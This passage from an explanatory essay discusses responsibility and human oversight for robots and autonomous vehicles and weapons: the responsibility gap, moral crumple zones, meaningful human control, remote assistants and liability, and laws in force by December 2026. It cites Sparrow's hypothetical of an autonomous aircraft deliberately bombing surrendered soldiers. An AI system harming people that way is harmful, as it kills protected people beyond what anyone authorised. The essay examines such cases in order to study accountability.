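|---|---|---|
| Time available | Harm takes a minute or more to develop | Harm develops within a second or two |
| Link quality | The connection is quick and steady | It is slow, or likely to fail or be attacked |
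| Reversibility | A mistake would be permanent | A mistake is cheap to undo |
| Novel situations | They are common, and she can see what is unusual | The work repeats and tests have covered it |
| Stopping | The robot can wait safely for her | Stopping creates a danger of its own |

At the kitchen table, the robot should clearly ask a person about the pill bottle, because a mistake could do lasting harm and waiting does little harm. Catching a slipping glass is just as clearly a job for software.

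Other tasks have some features that favour asking a person and others that favour letting the software act. Hitting a child is irreversible, which favours asking a person, but there is no time to do so when a child steps in front of a car. The software has to brake, and people can apply their judgement only beforehand, for example by setting a lower speed outside schools. In surgery, a torn artery is urgent, dangerous to leave alone and sometimes unfamiliar, so hospitals still keep a surgeon beside the patient during long-distance operations.

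The features can also change while the robot is working. In San Francisco, waiting for advice was harmless until the power cut, when it blocked a road.

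## Who is answerable and what the law requires

Accidents will sometimes happen even under the safest form of control. Someone then has to compensate the victim, explain what went wrong and, if anyone behaved badly, take the blame. Different people may do each of these. An insurer may pay for a crash it had no part in, and an engineer may explain a fault that a colleague introduced years earlier. Arguments about responsibility for robots get muddled when people treat payment, explanation and blame as the same thing.

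### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. In outline, he reasons like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer answers for a machine that doesn't work as described, and the user answers for misusing it.
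3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, and neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict or control the result.
4. The machine can't take responsibility either.

So some of what such a machine does is nobody's responsibility. Suppose a tidying robot spends months learning what its owner throws away, then puts a half-full pill bottle in the bin. No programmer wrote a rule that led to this, and the owner never meant to teach it one.

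Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. In his view, an army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and nobody can fairly answer for these. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. He compares them to the parents of a grown-up child. The commander sent the weapon into action but didn't choose to bomb those soldiers. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

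Both arguments assume that responsibility requires control over the particular outcome, and critics usually attack this assumption. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible if it gets out, because he chose to run the risk. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon knowing it may attack surrendering soldiers is reckless, whichever soldiers it attacks. Matthias's third premise also fits few of today's robots. Their makers mostly train a model, test it and then install it, so the company decides when the robot's behaviour changes, even if the company can't predict every effect.

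Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide how to test a machine, when to release it and who must answer for it.

These replies deal with recklessness and carelessness, but some harms will remain where everyone took proper care and the risk was worth taking. Critics can say that such a harm is just an accident, like a crash caused by a crack in an axle that no inspection would have found, so nobody is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility. Sparrow would answer that his aircraft didn't malfunction like an axle, because it selected those men and killed them. The disagreement is about whether a machine's choice of target is an event or an action. If it is an action, it seems to need someone who did it. Calling the result an accident seems natural when a robot bins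 a bottle, but is much harder to accept when a robot kills someone.

A separate difficulty is that many people contribute to one harm. AIhub describes the usual way of finding fault as identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach of it to an injury. That is hard when the behaviour resulted from training data, design choices and live inputs that different people controlled. But this is a different problem from having no one responsible, and courts have long divided damages between several wrongdoers.

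One way to close much of the gap is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Rachum-Twaig (2020) proposes a list of duties for the people behind AI-based robots, which could include monitoring the robots, building in emergency brakes, and continuing to support and patch them. A company that failed to meet these duties would be presumed negligent, while one that met them would face only the ordinary law. The owner of the tidying robot would no longer have to show that someone could have foreseen the loss of her pills. She could instead ask whether the company monitored what its robots were throwing away. But such a list goes out of date, and it doesn't help her if the company did everything on it.

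In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested solving the problem more directly for weapons by having a senior officer agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that someone will answer for a death, but it doesn't give the officer any more power to prevent one.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a crash, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This person is usually the one closest to the machine when it fails, and often had little control over it.

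One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a light on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them.

The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, partly fits this pattern. She neglected her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But prosecutors charged nobody else, even though Uber's managers had removed other protections.

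A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can appear together. If a court punishes an operator for something she could hardly have prevented, the people who could have prevented it may never have to answer for it. Anyone named in advance as responsible therefore also needs some real control.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons since about 2013, and many governments took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions.

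*Tracking* requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. A robot tracks its owner's reasons if it usually leaves her pills out as a reminder but puts them away when her grandchild visits. Uber's test car failed this condition because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber presumably wanted the car to avoid pedestrians everywhere.

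*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the machine's design or use who can understand what the machine can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the robot directly. A robot could be under meaningful human control while its owner sleeps, if it responds to her reasons and an engineer who understands it is answerable for its design. A soldier who approves a target every few seconds from a blurred picture is in the loop, but the weapon hardly responds to his reasons because he has no time to form them.

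The definition is hard to apply. The owner, the grandchild's parents and the manufacturer may have conflicting reasons, and tracking doesn't specify whose should count. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold, so a company could claim to satisfy tracing by sending one manager on a course. The definition does explain why the officer who accepts blame in advance doesn't solve Sparrow's problem. Her acceptance makes the outcome traceable to someone, but it doesn't make the weapon respond to anyone's reasons.

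### From trolley driver to assistant

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, asks when a driver stops being a driver. In a thought experiment from February 2026, he imagines a trolley that follows a guide wire along public roads, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights.

1. A driver in the trolley works an accelerator and a brake. She mistakes a red light for green, sets off and hits someone. She is responsible, and the victim can sue her employer.
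2. The company moves her to an office with a video feed and the same pedals.
3. It replaces the pedals with a touch screen that has two buttons, "stop" and "go".
4. Software now stops and starts the trolley, while she watches and must correct its mistakes.
5. When the software can't tell what colour a light is, the trolley stops and asks her. She presses "go" for green or "stop" for red.
6. The software becomes so reliable that nobody needs to watch. She works in a call centre and connects to a trolley only when it has a question. Her answer goes into a neural network trained to act on it, so pressing "go" practically always moves the trolley.
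7. The company changes nothing technical. It renames her a "remote assistant" and announces that assistants give advice but don't directly drive.

In general robotics terms, her role moves from remote operation to supervised autonomy to remote assistance. Koopman can find no step at which she obviously stops being responsible for a wrong answer, and the last step changes only her title. But the company can then argue that no person was driving, so any fault must lie in the design. Victims would have to bring a product liability case, which is slower, more expensive and harder to win than a negligence claim against a driver. Koopman calls this laundering human mistakes through a machine that can't be held to account.

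Besides the school bus in Austin, he cites another real example of this danger. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, lost control and fell, though nobody reported an injury. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a more general form of the same evasion, in which someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology take the action.

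The argument works better for the last step than for the whole series. Small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is decisive. Between steps 5 and 6 the woman stops watching the road, so she has to answer each question without having seen what led up to it. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for everything a driver should notice. But she still answers the question about the light, and she can do so carelessly.

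Koopman, who points out that he isn't a lawyer, also overstates the legal effect when he calls companies immune to negligence claims over their technology. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case that Lawfare discusses in its history of product liability, manufacturers have had to answer for their own negligence even to people they never dealt with. People who aren't driving can also owe others reasonable care. A road worker who waves a car into the path of a lorry can be negligent, and a court could treat the assistant in the same way, whatever her title. Renaming her role gives the company an argument that may well fail, but the victim still has to pay lawyers to defeat it.

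### What the industry replies

The companies say that their software alone drives. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the Senate that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that assistants only provide an input (Yoshida, *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*). Waymo's help pages describe the car as "responsible for its own driving at all times" (Koopman, 2026, *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). According to an industry consortium's guidance, remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions such as driving.

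This is a reasonable description of the engineering. The assistant doesn't steer or brake, she sees the video after a slight delay, and the software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist. If the law treated her as the driver, it might also hold her responsible for a crash she couldn't have prevented.

But she may still have some responsibility. Working out the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, and the car asked her because it couldn't do this reliably. Her answer must have been able to make a difference, or there would have been no reason to ask. The claim that the car is "responsible" is the weakest part of the reply, since a car can't pay damages or explain itself in court. Koopman notes with some scorn that Oklahoma's law nevertheless makes the computer the responsible party.

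Koopman proposes dropping the choice between "driver" and "assistant". *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six jobs that people do for these machines: operating, supervising, making decisions, responding to incidents, standing by and maintenance. Anyone doing one of these jobs has a duty to do it with reasonable care. Someone who only answers questions would be liable for careless answers, and so would her employer. The manufacturer and the operating company would then divide the cost between themselves, so the victim wouldn't have to work out whether a person or a product was at fault.

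In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) also wants to protect workers from unfair blame by holding the assistant and her employer accountable only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm. If a company gives people so little time or information that mistakes are inevitable, the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. This answers the industry's best objection, but it leaves courts with the difficult task of deciding in each case how well a reasonable person could have done with the same pictures in the same few seconds.

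The same reasoning applies beyond cars. Koopman imagines a case in which a surgeon uses a partly automated robot, a remote operator sends a dangerous command, and a company blames the robot arm's software, an explanation few patients would accept.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the driverless car that passed the school bus in Austin had hit a child. Her family could sue under three legal models, which differ mainly in what the family would have to prove.

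| Model | What the victim has to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the operator | That the remote worker was careless and that this caused the injury | The picture was unclear, or the software made the final decision |
| Treat the company as the driver | That the car caused the injury and, unless liability is strict, that a careful driver would have avoided it | A careful driver would have done the same |
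| Treat the harm as a product defect | That the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury | The design was reasonable, and a person gave the wrong answer |

If the family blames the operator, they have to show that a reasonably careful person would have recognised the bus from the same pictures. Her employer would normally pay the damages, because employers are liable for mistakes that employees make at work. A contractor's staff abroad would be harder to sue. A prosecutor would have to prove more than the family would, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

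Negligence can also lie in how the company organised the work. American judges sometimes test this with a formula from a 1947 case, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Imagine that one answer in 1,000 about school buses is wrong, that one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a child's injury, and that the injury is worth $10 million. The expected harm is $10 per question. If asking a second agent costs $1, leaving her out would be careless as long as she would catch more than one mistake in ten. These figures are invented, but they show that the agent who answered "No" may be the wrong person to sue.

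In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) would treat the company as the driver. In his view, a company operates its automated vehicles through machine agents, such as the driving software, and human agents, such as remote assistants. The family would then have to show only what the car did. The company would have to sort out whether the human agent misread the picture or the software misused her answer. Renaming anyone would bring no advantage, because the company would be the defendant in either case.

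Lawyers disagree about what standard the company should meet. Under a "reasonable computer driver" standard, the family would have to prove that the car drove worse than it should have. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the car caused the injury. Greenberg Traurig's *Self driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations* reported in May 2026 that some American courts had imposed strict liability but that legislatures had adopted neither standard. *Just Strict Liability* gives a moral reason for treating machines that assist a driver differently from those that replace her. A driver who uses technology to help her can still take care, so her liability should depend on whether she did. Someone who hands the driving over completely has given up the ability to take care, and should pay for the harm the machine causes even if it is efficient and low-risk.

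Strict liability doesn't suit every case. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what kind of risk remains after reasonable precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. A robotaxi company is a good candidate for strict liability because it controls the software, the staffing and the streets it serves, and its crashes are mostly separate events that an insurer can price. A householder who owns one robot controls much less. *Liability for Robots* would divide liability in a similar way, making operators and victims responsible for their own negligence and the manufacturer responsible for the remaining harm. This would give operators and victims a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to develop safer robots.

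A company's public promise to pay does not replace a rule. Many writers, relying on press coverage of what executives said in 2022, believed that Mercedes-Benz had accepted legal liability for its automated driving feature. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* withdraws its earlier praise for the company.

*Product defect* claims are often called strict liability, but they are harder to win than that name suggests. American courts usually judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, a test that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers closer to negligence. In many states the family would have to propose a better design and hire experts to explain it. In the school-bus case, they could argue that the software shouldn't have let one person's answer settle the matter. The company would reply that a human mistake isn't a product defect.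 Tschider's argument that a human in the loop can't make up for poor design supports the family.

The company also holds most of the evidence. Smith describes a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. For years Tesla insisted it didn't have key data about the crash, until an independent expert recovered the data from a module in the car. The jury divided the fault between the driver and Tesla, and awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Victims without such an expert might have got nothing from Tesla.

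The European Union has made this kind of case easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

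Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, the manufacturer of a surgical robot can meet its duty to patients by giving their doctor adequate warnings. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* warns that a broad reading of the doctrine could keep courts from examining whether developers acted reasonably, leaving the surgeon to take the blame for software she had no way of checking. It also argues that patients should receive compensation when a robot replaces professional review altogether and causes a preventable injury, because a person in the loop might have avoided it.

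Treating the company as the driver is the most convincing of the three models for driverless taxis. It gives the victim one defendant and puts the cost on the people who set staffing levels and approve software. But a rich company may treat damages as an ordinary expense, so regulators also need rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Those rules should require that someone be able to prevent harm.

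### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | When it applies | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1246 | From 1 July 2028 | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In stages; the main scheme needs further regulations | An authorised company or licensed operator |
| German remote-driving ordinance | Since 1 December 2025, for five years | The remote driver and the vehicle's keeper |
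| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | The provider, with related duties for the organisation using it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | In force; version of January 2023 | Developers, commanders and operators |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers must be in the United States and hold the right class of licence for California. The digest doesn't extend these requirements to remote assistants.

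Earlier versions of the bill put assistants under the same rule, including the May version described in Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are vastly different. By June the bill defined them separately, as Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) records. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore probably keep answering questions if their work counts as assistance. In California, the distinction that Koopman's seventh step exploits now determines whether the job can go abroad.

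The location rule is mostly useful after a crash, because police can test a remote driver in Michigan for alcohol and a prosecutor doesn't need to extradite her. The licence requirement may help beforehand by making her slightly more competent.

Other parts of the law do more to prevent harm. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. Waymo's service lacked this capacity during San Francisco's power cut. Companies must also send local technicians immediately after a crash or when emergency services ask, and tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. The technicians must be able to move or tow a car, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A city can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if the car blocks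 emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

Since July 2026, driverless car companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of a request. Another law, AB 1777, now lets police send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule. But Smith warned in February 2026 that a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives could stop states from requiring manual controls for emergency crews.

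**The United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to avoid creating a moral crumple zone. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. A company must vouch for the car's safety for as long as it is in use. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Companies and responsible managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information.

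Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately in the driving, so a company can't pass the self-driving test by relying on a remote worker with a stop button. Victims don't need to identify who was at fault, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

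The Act therefore works well for deciding who pays. A remote worker's ability to prevent harm will depend on the operator licensing rules, and the government planned to complete the scheme only in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission advised that Britain should not allow direct remote driving from abroad until international agreements are in place. It also recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

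**Germany.** The *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* allows people to drive cars remotely in approved areas, as a five-year trial. The remote driver counts legally as the driver, and has continuous control of the car and a real chance of preventing a crash. Remote drivers need suitable training, and the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the connection fails.

She also carries some legal risk. German law presumes that a driver was at fault after an accident, so she has to show that she wasn't. The keeper of the vehicle is liable without fault and must have insurance, so victims can usually get compensation without blaming her. A separate German law of 2021 requires self-driving cars to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the driving system off. This is close to Koopman's idea of a duty that fits the job, since the supervisor doesn't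 have to watch every car constantly.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the most detailed account of what oversight requires. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice problems, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

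That list covers several of the conditions under which a supervisor makes work safer. It doesn't require proof that she catches more mistakes than she causes, the kind of evidence Ben Green wants before anyone relies on human oversight. It also doesn't specify how many machines she may supervise. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, and the Act excludes military systems.

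The duties will also take effect later than first planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports two new dates, the earlier for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Machinery Regulation is more concrete. Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a function that lets a remote supervisor see what they are doing, receive warnings of danger, and stop them or move them to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless that function is active. For a robot cart in a warehouse, this gives the supervisor the means to prevent harm that develops slowly enough for her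 to react, but it doesn't ensure that she is awake or has only a few carts to watch.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

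Under the directive, the commander who decides to use the weapon is the person most clearly answerable. She can prevent harm by choosing where and when to release it, and she must make that choice with care and within the laws of war. Holding her answerable meets Sparrow's objection if she understood the risk, but it doesn't protect a soldier who surrenders after the radio link is lost, when she can no longer call off the weapon.

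No international treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations. The main negotiations are under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is stronger than the Pentagon's wording because it includes control as well as judgement. States would still have to agree on what counts as appropriate. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.
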